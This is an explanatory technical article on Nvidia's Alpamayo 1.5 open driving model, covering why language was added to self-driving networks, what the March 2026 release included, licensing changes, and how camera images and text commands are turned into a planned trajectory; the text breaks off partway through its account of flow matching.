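# Alpamayo 1.5: Nvidia's open driving model that takes spoken-language commands

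## Background: driving models that explain themselves in text

Alpamayo 1.5 is a neural network for driving that Nvidia, the American chip company, released in March 2026 for developers to download. It takes in video from a car's cameras, a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, a typed instruction such as "turn left in 200m". It returns a planned path for the next 6.4 seconds and a short text giving a reason for that path. Engineers call this kind of network a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Most self-driving software has not used language, and the case for adding it starts with the weaknesses of two older designs.

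### From separate modules to a single network

The older approach to self-driving splits the task into stages. A perception module finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians in the sensor data. A prediction module estimates where other road users will go next, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module turns that path into steering and braking. Engineers can test each stage separately, and when the car makes a mistake, they have a fair chance of finding the stage responsible.

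Problems arise between the stages. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers may tune perception to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the summaries passed from one stage to the next discard information. If a mattress is lying across the lane and the perception module has no category for mattresses, the planner receives a wrong label or nothing at all, and even an excellent planner cannot recover the lost information. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that hand-written rules often fail in complex or unusual scenes.

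End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one network that turns camera images directly into a path or steering commands. The name is a little misleading because many current end-to-end systems still contain recognisable parts, such as an internal map of free space. Guan and colleagues argue that these systems are end-to-end because developers train all the parts together towards the final driving behaviour.

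Developers usually train such a network to imitate human drivers. They collect recordings of people driving, give the network the camera images and adjust it until its output resembles what the driver did. The method scales well because recordings are plentiful, but most of them show easy driving.

### Why rare situations defeat imitation

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Waymo measured how rare unusual scenes are in ordinary driving data. They ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find scenes such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. Only 6,888 miles matched, about 0.1% of the total. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of those matches, including a flock of birds and a falling scooter, which left about 0.03% of the total. Engineers call these rare cases the long tail. The 0.03% figure depends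 on Waymo's choice of filters, but even if it were wrong by a factor of ten, a network learning from ordinary logs would still train almost entirely on uneventful driving.

Collecting more of the same data helps less than one might expect, and Liu and Feng (2022) give a mathematical reason in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. At each training step, the computer estimates how to adjust the network by averaging the adjustments that a batch of examples suggests. Liu and Feng prove that if the useful signal about safety comes only from a small fraction ρ of critical moments, and ordinary moments contribute only noise, the variance of this estimate is at least 1/ρ times what it would be with the ordinary contributions set to zero. If one moment in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger. The proof assumes that the size of an example's contribution does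 not depend on whether the moment is critical. Liu and Feng think this is most plausible early in training, when the network's settings are still close to random, so the factor of a million is better read as an illustration than as a forecast. The obvious remedy is to train on the critical moments alone, but someone has to find them first, and crashes are not enough because the network also needs near misses, in which a driver got out of trouble.

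Errors also compound in models trained by imitation. Human drivers rarely straddle a lane line, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from doing so. A network that drifts slightly off the human path therefore enters situations that were rare in its training data, makes a worse decision, and drifts further. Developers can add artificial disturbances and recoveries to the data, as in several systems that Guan and colleagues describe, but how well this works depends on which disturbances the developers think of.

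A network can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the network can match the human almost perfectly by braking whenever the light is on, without learning anything about the pedestrian who made the driver brake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed that this happens in several control tasks and in realistic driving settings, and that giving the network more information can make its performance worse. False and true causes often occur together in everyday traffic, so the mistake may stay hidden until an unusual scene contains one without the other.

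### What language adds

A VLA combines a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, with a part that produces driving actions. Hu and colleagues write this as a = H(F(x)), where x is the inputs (images, text and the state of the car), F is the vision-language model and H is the part that turns F's internal result into an action a. The hope is that F brings general knowledge to driving. A model trained on many pictures and sentences that include mattresses, none of them about driving, might respond sensibly to a mattress on a motorway even if no driving log contains that scene.

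Text also gives people a way to tell the car where to go. A purely imitative network can't tell which way to go at a junction, because the same camera view can precede a left turn or no turn. Researchers dealt with this years ago by giving the network a route command, but the commands were crude. Waymo's dataset has only three, for left, right and straight on, and they don't cover lane changes or speed. Sentences can give much more detailed instructions. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) criticizes driving networks without language for offering no principled way to inspect their reasoning or steer them with explicit commands.

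Written reasons are meant to address the part of that complaint about inspection. A reasoning trace is a short text, generated by the model, that gives its driving decision and the causes of that decision. In an example Nvidia published for the first Alpamayo model, a car is passing roadworks and the trace begins "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones". The cones are the cause of the decision to nudge left, and the planned path should show a small movement in that direction.

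Chatbots often answer hard questions better when they first generate intermediate steps, and *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the Nvidia paper that introduced the model family, applies the same argument to driving. Writing out its reasoning lets a model work through alternatives before it commits to a movement. The text also gives developers something extra to grade during training. A recorded path shows only that the driver slowed down, but a good reasoning trace names the pedestrian the driver slowed for, which might help the network avoid mistakes like the brake-light one.

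A written reasoning trace can also help engineers find the source of a driving error. If a car fails to slow for a cyclist and the trace doesn't include the cyclist, engineers would look first at perception. If the trace includes both the cyclist and a decision to brake, but the planned path keeps the same speed, the fault probably lies between the reasoning and the action. A separate program could compare the text with the path while the car is moving and raise an alarm when they don't match.

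All of this assumes that the text is related to how the model chooses its path, which a fluent explanation does not prove. Guan and colleagues point out that persuasive explanations do not make a model a better driver if its paths are poor. They also warn that language models can invent facts about a scene, and that generating text takes time, which is short in a moving car. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (March 2026) introduces a thousand short recordings of mostly unusual driving scenes, and its title states its main finding.

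### How researchers score a planned path

The output that matters for safety is the trajectory, the car's planned path. Alpamayo's trajectory has 64 positions and headings, one pair for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

The easier way to judge a trajectory is an open-loop test. Researchers pause a recorded drive, ask the model for a path and compare it with the one the human driver took. The model doesn't control the car, so its mistakes don't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test the model drives, usually in simulation, and its actions change what the cameras show, so if it drifts towards the kerb, the kerb is closer in the next image.

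The most common open-loop measure for Alpamayo is minADE6. ADE stands for average displacement error, the distance between the model's position and the human's, averaged over time steps: ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ − hₜ‖, where pₜ is the model's position at step t, hₜ is the human's, and T is the number of steps. The model produces six candidate paths, and minADE6 is the lowest ADE among them, so a lower score means a closer match to the human path.

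A simplified example has two candidates instead of six, and only four time steps. A human driver steered around a parked van. Candidate A also goes around it, a little wider, and after one, two, three and four seconds it is 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 metres from the human path, an average of 0.5 metres. Candidate B brakes and waits behind the van, and its distances are 0.5, 2.5, 6 and 11 metres, an average of 5 metres. The score is the smaller average, 0.5 metres.

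Waiting behind the van may have been safe, yet by distance alone B looks ten times worse than A. Xu and colleagues make this objection to distance scores in general, since many scenes allow several reasonable paths and the recording holds only one. The score also counts only the best candidate, so B could have driven straight into the van and the result would still be 0.5 metres. A model can therefore score well by having one good path among its six, even if it would not choose that path. In *Alpamayo-R1*, a small version of the model had a minADE6 of 0.955 metres over six seconds. On a related test, the path that a model of the same size ranked as most likely was off from the human path by 2.12 metres on average.

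*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant relation between open-loop distance error and a closed-loop driving score (a rank correlation of −0.36, with p = 0.43). The system with the smallest error, 0.73 metres, had the second-worst driving score, while the system with the best score had an error of 0.92 metres. The sample is tiny and the correlation is in the expected direction, so a modest relation could well exist. The paper also found that a different open-loop score, based on collisions, leaving the road and progress along the route, correlated strongly with closed-loop driving across eight systems (0.90). The problem seems to be more with measuring distance than with open-loop testing itself.

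A Waymo team found a regular relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures as it increased data and computing power within one family of models, but not across different designs. A drop in minADE6 from one Alpamayo version to the next may therefore be more meaningful than a comparison with a rival's model, although the versions differ in more than scale.

Closed-loop tests have limits too. Nvidia's simulator, AlpaSim, rebuilds scenes from real drives and generates new camera views when the simulated car leaves the recorded path. But in the tests for *Alpamayo-R1*, the other vehicles and the pedestrians repeated their recorded movements, so they could not react to the simulated car. If it edged out, for example, the other vehicles could not slow down to let it in, as real drivers might.

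### Level 4, and four Nvidia names

Nvidia presents Alpamayo as a tool for building Level 4 vehicles. The levels, from 0 to 5, come from a standard by SAE, an engineering association. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, describes them in plain language in *Levels of Automation*. At Level 2 the driver remains fully responsible for driving, and at Level 3 the driver must be available to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car drives itself within limited service areas and needs no human to operate it, and at Level 5 it does so without the area limits. Under SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a level applies to the driving feature in use at a given moment, so a downloadable neural network has no level of its own. Nvidia also uses the label "Level 2++", which is not one of SAE's six levels.

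Four Nvidia names are easy to confuse. Alpamayo is the family of open models, together with driving data and the AlpaSim simulator. DRIVE AV is Nvidia's complete driving software for cars, which Nvidia describes as an end-to-end AI system running beside a classical safety system. DRIVE Hyperion is a reference design for a car's computers and sensors. Nvidia's *DRIVE Hyperion* lists two main processors, 14 exterior cameras, nine radars and one lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance) for the current version. Halos is the safety layer, and Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists hardware protections, independent checks on the driving model and an inspection laboratory as parts of it, as well as software.

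Nvidia does not clearly distinguish the downloadable Alpamayo model from DRIVE AV, its driving software. Nvidia says on its DRIVE AV product page that the software's end-to-end part uses an Alpamayo model. But Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a reference page on the Alpamayo family, describes the published models as data-centre tools from which developers derive smaller models to run in a car. DRIVE AV probably contains one of these smaller models. If so, a result for the downloadable model does not show how the software in a Mercedes performs.

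Alpamayo began in October 2025 as a research paper on a model then called Alpamayo-R1. Nvidia released the model as Alpamayo 1 on 5 January 2026 at CES, the technology trade show in Las Vegas, as part of a public family that also included AlpaSim and 1,727 hours of recorded driving.

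## What Nvidia released in March 2026 and what it meant by steerable

The January launch at CES was partly a change of name. Developers could already download the model's weights, the billions of numbers that a network learns in training. Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1* model card, a page listing the model's inputs, outputs, training data and tests, dates their release to 3 December 2025. The launch also brought far more publicity. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the model "the world's first thinking, reasoning autonomous vehicle AI", as Axios reported in *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026).

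Nvidia also said at CES that later models would have more flexible inputs and outputs and "options for commercial usage", according to the announcement text in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles*. The more flexible inputs arrived ten weeks later with Alpamayo 1.5, but permission for commercial use didn't come until the summer.

### From announcement to working download

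Nvidia announced Alpamayo 1.5 on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. The press release (Nvidia, 2026) was mostly about carmakers adopting DRIVE Hyperion, with a few paragraphs on the new model near the end. The same day, Nvidia published a more technical post, *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

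Nobody could download the model yet. According to the post, most of its links would start working over the next few days, and a reader soon complained that the links to the weights and the code led to "page not found" errors. The post's author told the reader to check back early the following week, and later confirmed that the links were live. Nvidia's model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), lists the release date as Thursday, 19 March, so some developers may have had to wait a few days after the official date.

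The training scripts, which developers can use to continue training the model on their own driving data, took longer. Developers can either give the model examples to copy (supervised fine-tuning) or score its outputs and make the better ones more likely (reinforcement learning, or RL). Nvidia wrote in the press release that Alpamayo "now includes" the scripts, but in the technical post it offered them for Alpamayo 1 and said support for 1.5 would follow "soon". The update log in Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1* code repository lists the scripts under April, and in May Nvidia moved them to a shared repository called Alpamayo Recipes.

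Nvidia also announced the reasoning labels, which are human-checked reasoning traces for part of its public driving data, before readers could find them. The announcement came on 16 March, but a reader who looked for the labels found nothing. The post's author promised them within days and, after another reader asked for news, eventually reported that both the labels and the scripts were out. By August the public set held 2,077 labels on 1,740 short clips, according to Nvidia's reference page for the Alpamayo family. Nvidia trained Alpamayo 1.5 on about three million reasoning traces, which it has kept private. Outside developers can therefore study what a good trace looks like and fine-tune the model on a small sample, but they can't repeat the original training.

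Nvidia changed the names again in the summer, when it added the larger Alpamayo 2 Super to the family. It renamed the two older models Alpamayo 1 Nano and Alpamayo 1.5 Nano without changing the models themselves.

### What changed from Alpamayo 1

The Alpamayo-R1 model that Nvidia released in December had less built into it than the version in the company's paper. Nvidia explains in the repository's FAQ that it had experimented with route instructions, general question answering and "meta-actions", which are short labels for manoeuvres such as yielding or changing lanes. The released model had none of these, and it also lacked the RL post-training that the paper describes.

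Alpamayo 1.5 filled most of these gaps without growing.

| | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date of weights | 3 December 2025 | 19 March 2026 |
| Route instruction as input | No | Yes, as text |
| Question answering | No | Yes |
| RL post-trained weights | No | Yes |
| Backbone | Cosmos-Reason | Cosmos-Reason2 |
| Cameras | Four | Four by default; other numbers possible |
| Size | 8.2 billion parameters in the backbone, 2.3 billion in the action expert | The same |
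| Reasoning traces used in training | 700,000 | 3 million |
| Licence at release | Non-commercial | Non-commercial |
| Licence by August 2026 | OpenMDW-1.1, commercial use allowed | OpenMDW-1.1, commercial use allowed |

The backbone is the vision-language model that takes in the images and text and writes the reasoning trace. Cosmos-Reason is Nvidia's line of such models, trained to reason about physical scenes. The smaller action expert produces the trajectory. The backbone and action expert together have about 10.5 billion parameters, which Nvidia rounds to 10 billion.

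Nvidia lists 80,000 hours of driving video for both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5. But the backbone, the number of reasoning traces, the navigation text and the RL stage all changed, so if 1.5 drives better, comparing the two models can't show which change was responsible. Nvidia's figures for the number of reasoning traces used for Alpamayo 1 also conflict. Its August reference page lists three million for both models, while the Alpamayo 1 model card lists 700,000. The card is probably the better source because Nvidia wrote it for that model alone.

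Alpamayo 1.5 still lacks meta-actions, which are labels such as "yield". They would have been useful to a company with a conventional planning module, which could process them more easily than English sentences. Nvidia lists meta-actions only for Alpamayo 2 Super.

In the press release, Nvidia presented "flexible multi-camera support" as a way to reuse one driving system across different vehicles and sensor layouts. The technical post also mentions not being locked to a fixed set of sensors. This would be convenient, since a delivery van and a small hatchback rarely carry the same cameras in the same places.

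Nvidia, however, describes a default of four cameras on the model card: one wide and one telephoto facing forward, and one facing each side. Each supplies four frames covering the last 0.4 seconds. Nvidia says the model is "primarily trained and only tested under this setting". Alpamayo 1.5 can also produce a path from three cameras or six, but the card contains no evidence about how good that path will be.

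The sentence deserves limited weight, partly because it appears word for word on the Alpamayo 1 card and Nvidia may have copied it without reconsidering it. The vehicles that collected the training data also carried between two and six cameras, which suggests that the model saw some variety. But Nvidia reports no test results for any other number of cameras, so a carmaker with a different layout would have to run its own tests.

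None of the four default cameras faces backwards. This may not matter much for a turn at a junction, but it matters more for an instruction such as "move into the left lane", because a human driver would check the mirror for a faster car coming up behind. Nvidia says the all-round camera view in Alpamayo 2 Super helps with lane changes and merges.

### Why developers wanted to steer the model

*Inside NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, NuRec, and AlpaDreams* (Rubloff, 2026) contains an interview from GTC with Matt Cragun, the Nvidia product director in charge of simulation, tools and models for autonomous vehicle development. Cragun explained that Nvidia made the new version because developers who had tried Alpamayo 1 said that "in order to deploy it" they needed a way to guide the model towards specific decisions, such as a right turn at the next corner.

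A route input is a basic requirement. Alpamayo 1 didn't have one, so it had the same trouble at junctions as any purely imitative network. A research team comparing predicted paths with recorded ones can tolerate that, but a taxi company can't.

Rubloff had offered two examples before Cragun gave one. A user might ask the car to take an upcoming exit, or ask what it was thinking as it came to a stop sign. Cragun agreed with both and then talked only about navigation. Taking the exit requires a different path, while the question about the stop sign requires only an answer. Nvidia's documents use "interactive" and "steerable" to cover both kinds of request, and the press release adds another, asking the car to drive in a certain way.

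### Telling the car where to go

Route instructions are the best-documented type of command. In the technical post, Nvidia calls the feature "text-guided trajectory planning" and gives "turn left in 200m" as a sample command. The model card lists "user commands and navigation guidance" among the text inputs and includes navigation guidance in the training data. Nvidia's August reference page defines text-guided planning as conditioning the trajectory on "natural-language navigation commands", which is narrower than some of the company's other descriptions.

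The phrase "navigation guidance" is new to the Alpamayo 1.5 card, but "user commands" is not. The Alpamayo 1 card already listed "user commands" as an input, although Nvidia stated in the repository that the model accepted no route instructions. The phrase therefore isn't evidence that 1.5 follows arbitrary commands. It may simply refer to the standard text prompt that requests a reason and a path.

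Alpamayo plans a path 6.4 seconds ahead, which is about 89 metres at 50 km/h. The sample command to turn left in 200 metres refers to a turn well beyond the end of that path, so at first the model can only prepare for it, for instance by choosing the correct lane. A navigation program would presumably have to repeat the instruction as the distance shrinks, as a satnav does.

Engineers can also use this feature without a car. In its technical post, Nvidia suggests giving the model different navigation commands for the same recorded scene and comparing the results. If the recorded car went straight through a crossroads, an engineer could ask the model for a left turn instead. The resulting plan might reveal a problem with oncoming traffic that the original drive didn't expose.

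The documents show that Nvidia trained the model to take route instructions and gave developers a way to supply them, but the release did not include a measure of how reliably the model follows them. The three evaluations at the end of the model card cover question answering, simulated driving and the distance between planned and human paths. None of them separately measures how often the car turns left when instructed to.

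### Asking the model a question

A question produces a text answer and contains no instruction to change how the car moves. A developer might show the model a recorded junction and ask whether the traffic light is red or which vehicle has priority. In the technical post, Nvidia recommends using such questions to sort and label driving data, which is dull and expensive work for people. A team with thousands of hours of video could ask the model whether each clip shows an ambulance, for example, and keep the ones that do.

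The model card has more direct evidence for question answering than for route following, because Nvidia reports the model's score on LingoQA, a test made of questions about driving scenes. Alpamayo 1 could not answer such questions.

Nvidia also claims that engineers can ask the model about its driving decisions. The press release mentions "querying model decisions", and a promotional page says this makes safety auditing easier. Answers about why the model braked are harder to check than answers about what is in the picture. Anyone can look at the image and see whether the light was red, but a fluent reason for braking may have little to do with what produced the path. LingoQA scores don't show whether such reasons are accurate, because the test asks about recorded scenes and doesn't check the answers against the model's own path.

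"Steerable" is a slightly odd word for question answering, which makes the model easier to work with but doesn't steer it.

### Telling the car how to drive

Nvidia made its broadest claim in the press release, where it wrote that the new inputs let developers "steer behavior and specify constraints directly through navigation and text prompts". It also mentioned "applying updated behavioral guidance" after replaying a difficult event. Nvidia gave no example instructions, but a reader could reasonably take this to mean ones such as "stay below 30 km/h past the school" or "leave extra room for cyclists".

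Neither the technical post nor the model card contains an example of a speed limit, a minimum distance or a cautious driving style given as text. The card's description of the training text mentions reasoning traces and navigation guidance, but has no separate category for instructions of this sort. Nvidia mentions "desired driving behaviors" in the technical post when it describes the RL scripts, which let a developer train the model further by rewarding it for driving in the preferred way. That changes the model's weights, unlike typing a request while the car is running.

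Nvidia nevertheless later marketed the model as steerable without training. Its promotional page *What are the best tools for AV teams* (2026), updated at the end of May, recommends Alpamayo 1.5 to teams that want to set "behavioral policies" without modifying the weights. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* (2026), which covered the March announcement, had already reported that developers could steer driving behaviour directly through text prompts. The article closely follows Nvidia's wording and does not test the claim.

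"Constraint" may be too strong a word for a text instruction to Alpamayo 1.5. The text is one more input to a neural network. It can make a slower path more likely, but the release documents describe no mechanism that would rule out a fast one. In a conventional planner, an engineer can program a speed limit so that every path that breaks it is rejected. A company that needed a firm limit with Alpamayo 1.5 would still have to check the trajectory with separate software.

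In a video during Huang's keynote at GTC, Nvidia showed a car responding to a request about driving style. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026) of the event, a person says "Hey, Mercedes, can we speed up?" and the car replies that it will. In other clips, the car announces a lane change to follow its route and explains that it is going around a double-parked vehicle.

The video is weak evidence about the downloadable model, though. The narrator credits "NVIDIA Alpamayo" without giving a version, and a few seconds of edited video can't show how often such requests work or what happens when speeding up would be unsafe. The person also speaks to the car, but Alpamayo 1.5 accepts only text, so another program must at least have transcribed the speech. That program might also have adjusted an ordinary cruising-speed setting without involving the driving model.

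The Mercedes that journalists rode in at GTC was certainly a different system from the four-camera model on Hugging Face. It had ten cameras and five radars, and it ran a second, "fully traceable" set of software alongside Alpamayo, according to TechRadar's *I took a ride in an Nvidia-powered autonomous Mercedes at GTC 2026* (2026). Nvidia does not identify the car in the keynote video as the same one, but if it had a similar design, its behaviour would be weak evidence of how the open model responds when a developer types "speed up".

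Nvidia may well have tried such prompts internally, and a model with a general language backbone might respond to some of them. Still, it is surprising that the company announced a feature so closely tied to safety without a single worked example. The press release ends with a standard legal notice that many of the products and features in it will arrive on a "when-and-if-available basis". The notice covers everything in the release, but it is more relevant to "specify constraints" than to "turn left in 200m".

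### When commercial use became possible

The press release was about production vehicles, but the licence for Alpamayo 1.5 did not at first allow commercial use. Nvidia confirms on its August reference page that "non-commercial" was the correct description at first release, and adds that some older text on the cards for both Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 still uses that description. During the spring, Nvidia called 1.5 "an open research foundation" on its developer site, which is consistent with the original licence.

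Nvidia allowed non-commercial use of Alpamayo 1 and offered commercial licences on request, according to its model card. The restriction also covered derivative works, according to z-lab's *Alpamayo 1 (R1) (FlashDrive)*, a page by outside developers who made a faster version of the model. A carmaker could therefore experiment freely but would have needed Nvidia's permission to fine-tune the model for a car it meant to sell.

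Nvidia's catalogue copy of the Alpamayo 1.5 card, last updated on 28 July 2026, lists a licence called OpenMDW-1.1 and describes the model as ready for commercial use. The date applies to the whole catalogue entry, so Nvidia may have changed the licence line somewhat earlier. On 4 August, Nvidia announced on its blog that it was applying OpenMDW to the entire Alpamayo family and that companies would no longer need additional permission.

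Old and new licence wording circulated together for a while. The chipmaker Renesas' page for its own version of the model, *Alpamayo1.5-10B*, describes the weights as OpenMDW-1.1 and, in the same line, as non-commercial with commercial licences on request. The non-commercial restriction looks like a leftover from the earlier terms. Renesas labels the page a placeholder, so it is weak evidence of which terms apply.

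OpenMDW-1.1 is a licence from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open software. It lets companies modify the model, build products from it and redistribute it, provided they keep the licence text and the notices of origin. It places no conditions on the model's outputs, so a company can train a smaller model on Alpamayo's trajectories and reasoning traces and use it in a car without the licence applying to that smaller model.

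In the Alpamayo 1 repository, Nvidia warned that the model was not a complete driving system, that it lacked important sensor inputs and backup safety mechanisms, and that nobody had validated it to automotive standards. The new licence permits commercial use, but it is not evidence of safety and did not change these facts about the older model. In its model card for 1.5, Nvidia still tells developers to test further before deployment, using data from their own intended use.

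There are also limits to how open the release is. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has approved the Apache 2.0 licence that covers Alpamayo's code but not OpenMDW-1.1, which covers the model. Nvidia's public driving data is under a stricter agreement that permits internal development using Nvidia technology and expires 12 months after the first download. Nvidia also offers Alpamayo 1.5 in a ready-to-run software package. Its *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) container page lists that package under Nvidia's own proprietary licence, even though the model inside is under OpenMDW. A company that wants the fewest conditions would download the weights and run them with the Apache-licensed code.

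## How camera images and text commands become a driving path

Suppose a developer gives Alpamayo 1.5 a recording of a car approaching a crossroads at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), with the instruction "turn left in 30m". The backbone processes the images and the instruction and generates a reasoning trace. The action expert then uses the backbone's stored internal results to produce a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds. At a steady 10 metres per second, the car would travel 64 metres in that time, so the whole turn can fit into one prediction.

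Nvidia's research paper *Alpamayo-R1* explains the networks and the mathematics but covers little of what happens when the program runs. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, based on the 3,462 lines of Python code that Nvidia released for Alpamayo 1. Most of their description should also apply to 1.5, because each of the model's two parts is the same size in both versions, and *VLADriveBench*, a study from Uber by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), describes the versions as sharing one architecture. The main exception is navigation text, which Alpamayo 1 did not accept.

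### Images, past motion and text become tokens

The input begins with 16 images, four from each of the four cameras, with each camera's images taken a tenth of a second apart. Nvidia's software first shrinks each image from 1,920 × 1,080 pixels to 576 × 320, according to the model card. This removes a lot of distant detail. A traffic light one metre tall and 100 metres away takes up about 0.6 degrees of the view. The wide front camera covers 120 degrees, so the light is roughly three pixels tall in its shrunken image. The telephoto camera covers only 30 degrees, so the light is about 11 pixels tall, which may be why two of the four cameras face forward.

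A language model works on a sequence of tokens, small units of data that it represents as long lists of numbers. A part of the backbone called the vision encoder cuts each image into small squares and converts them into tokens. In *Alpamayo-R1*, an image of 448 × 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so 16 such images would take 2,560. Alpamayo 1.5 uses somewhat larger images, and its token count probably differs.

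More cameras mean more tokens, and seven cameras with four frames each would need 4,480 at the paper's rate. The backbone can process sequences of different lengths, so developers can change the number of cameras without redesigning the network. Nvidia also tried a more compact encoding that combines all the cameras into three flat grids and uses 288 tokens per moment, however many cameras there are. But the paper's default is to encode each image separately, and Jeon and colleagues found the same approach in the released code for Alpamayo 1.

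The model also receives the car's last 16 positions and headings, which cover 1.6 seconds. A trajectory tokenizer converts them into number codes that share a vocabulary with the text. These positions and headings directly show the car's speed and whether it is already turning, which would be harder to work out from images alone.

The text comes partly from Nvidia and partly from the user. In the code for Alpamayo 1, the input starts with the images, followed by a fixed introduction describing the model as "a driving assistant that generates safe and accurate actions", then the past motion, and finally a fixed request for reasoning followed by a trajectory. Alpamayo 1.5 adds the navigation instruction to this input as text, before the reasoning trace.

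The images go back only 0.4 seconds, so nothing in the input shows a cyclist who disappeared behind a van two seconds ago.

### From the reasoning trace to the action expert

The tokens pass through 36 layers of the backbone's language model. In each layer, the network performs a calculation called attention. It computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with its own key and those of the tokens before it, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the corresponding values. A token in the reasoning trace can draw on the tokens for the instruction and for the part of an image that shows an oncoming car, if their keys match its query well.

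The backbone processes the whole input at once and then generates the reasoning trace one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities. For the car at the crossroads, the trace might be "Slow down to turn left at the intersection, yielding to the oncoming vehicle".

The program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them. The cache also connects the backbone to the action expert, and Jeon and colleagues found no separate interface between the two. The action expert receives the numbers that the backbone computed for each word, not the finished sentence as text. These numbers also contain information from the images and the instruction, so the stored state for "slow down" can hold more than a person gets from reading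 the words.

The action expert has 36 layers too. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how each layer attends to its own tokens, which represent the planned movement, and to the full cache of the matching backbone layer. The tenth layer, for example, uses the cache of the backbone's tenth layer. Nvidia gave both networks the same number of attention heads and the same attention dimensions, so the stored keys and values fit without conversion. Nvidia saved computing power by making the action expert's other internal dimensions smaller.

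The backbone could in principle generate the path itself. In training, it learns to express a path as 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 future steps. When the model drives, Nvidia uses the action expert instead, because it works on all 64 steps together, which is much faster than generating the tokens one by one.

### Why the model predicts acceleration and curvature

The action expert directly outputs an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second. Curvature measures how sharply the car is turning and equals one divided by the radius of the turn. A curvature of 0.05 per metre means a turn with a 20-metre radius, and a curvature of zero means a straight line.

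Nvidia first tried predicting positions directly, but *Alpamayo-R1* reports that sensor noise in the recorded positions often made training less stable. Small position errors look like sudden changes in speed. Suppose a car drives at a constant 10 metres per second, its position is recorded every tenth of a second, and one recorded position is 5 centimetres too far forward. The car seems to travel at 10.5 metres per second for one step and at 9.5 for the next. That implies braking at 10 m/s², about as hard as an emergency stop, and a network that learns to copy the recorded positions exactly also learns this false braking.

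The software that controls a car's steering and brakes would usually smooth out a jittery path anyway, so Nvidia smooths the training examples. For each recorded drive, it calculates a series of accelerations and curvatures that closely reproduces the path, using a penalty to suppress rapid fluctuations. The model learns to predict these values, and Nvidia reports that this led to better closed-loop driving.

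A fixed set of equations then converts the accelerations and curvatures into positions. Engineers call this a unicycle model, since it treats the car as a single wheel that can roll and turn but not slide sideways. If s is the speed, θ the heading, x and y the position, a the acceleration, κ the curvature and Δt the time step of 0.1 seconds, the values after one step (marked with ′) are:

- s′ = s + aΔt
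- θ′ = θ + κsΔt + ½κaΔt²
- x′ = x + ½Δt(s cos θ + s′ cos θ′)
- y′ = y + ½Δt(s sin θ + s′ sin θ′)

For example, the car starts a turn at 10 metres per second, with x pointing straight ahead and the heading at zero. Its acceleration is −1 m/s², which is gentle braking, and the curvature is 0.05 per metre. After one 0.1-second step, its speed is 10 − 0.1 = 9.9 metres per second. Its heading changes by 0.05 − 0.00025 = 0.04975 radians, a little under three degrees. The car moves forward by ½ × 0.1 × (10 + 9.9 × cos 0.04975), or 0.994 metres, and sideways by ½ × 0.1 × 9.9 × sin 0.04975, or 0.025 metres. The program starts the next step from these new values. If the acceleration and curvature stayed the same, the car would complete a 90-degree turn after about 3.9 seconds.

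This representation rules out many implausible paths. The car can't jump half a metre to the left between two steps, and it can't rotate on the spot, because its heading changes only while it is moving. Nvidia says on its reference page for the Alpamayo family that the unicycle model makes the paths "dynamically feasible".

That is true only up to a point, because the equations have no term for tyre grip. The sideways acceleration in a turn is the speed squared times the curvature. In the example it is already 5 m/s², which is an uncomfortably hard turn. At 30 metres per second, the same curvature would require 45 m/s², several times what an ordinary road car can manage, and the equations would still return a smooth path. The equations also don't include walls or other vehicles, so the model has to learn in training to avoid obstacles and impossible speeds.

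Small errors also build up, since each position depends on all the earlier accelerations and curvatures. If the curvature is wrong by only 0.001 per metre throughout a 64-metre path, the car ends up about 2 metres to one side of where it should be, which could put it in the next lane. If the model predicted positions directly, an error at one point would not automatically shift the later ones. Nvidia accepted this drawback in exchange for smoother paths and more stable training.

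### How noise becomes a path

The action expert starts with 128 random numbers and adjusts them in ten steps until they become the 64 accelerations and 64 curvatures that form a plan. Developers train it to do this with a method called flow matching.

In training, the program takes the correct list of actions from a recorded drive, A, and a list of random numbers, ε, and mixes them:

Aₜ = tA + (1 − t)ε

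As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture changes from pure noise to the recorded action; t is unrelated to time on the road. The straight line from the noise to the action has the direction u = A − ε. The action expert receives the mixture Aₜ, t and the backbone's cache, and training adjusts the expert so that its prediction, v, is as close as possible to u.

When the model drives, there is no recorded action to aim for. The program starts with fresh noise, asks the action expert for a direction, moves a tenth of the way along it and asks again:

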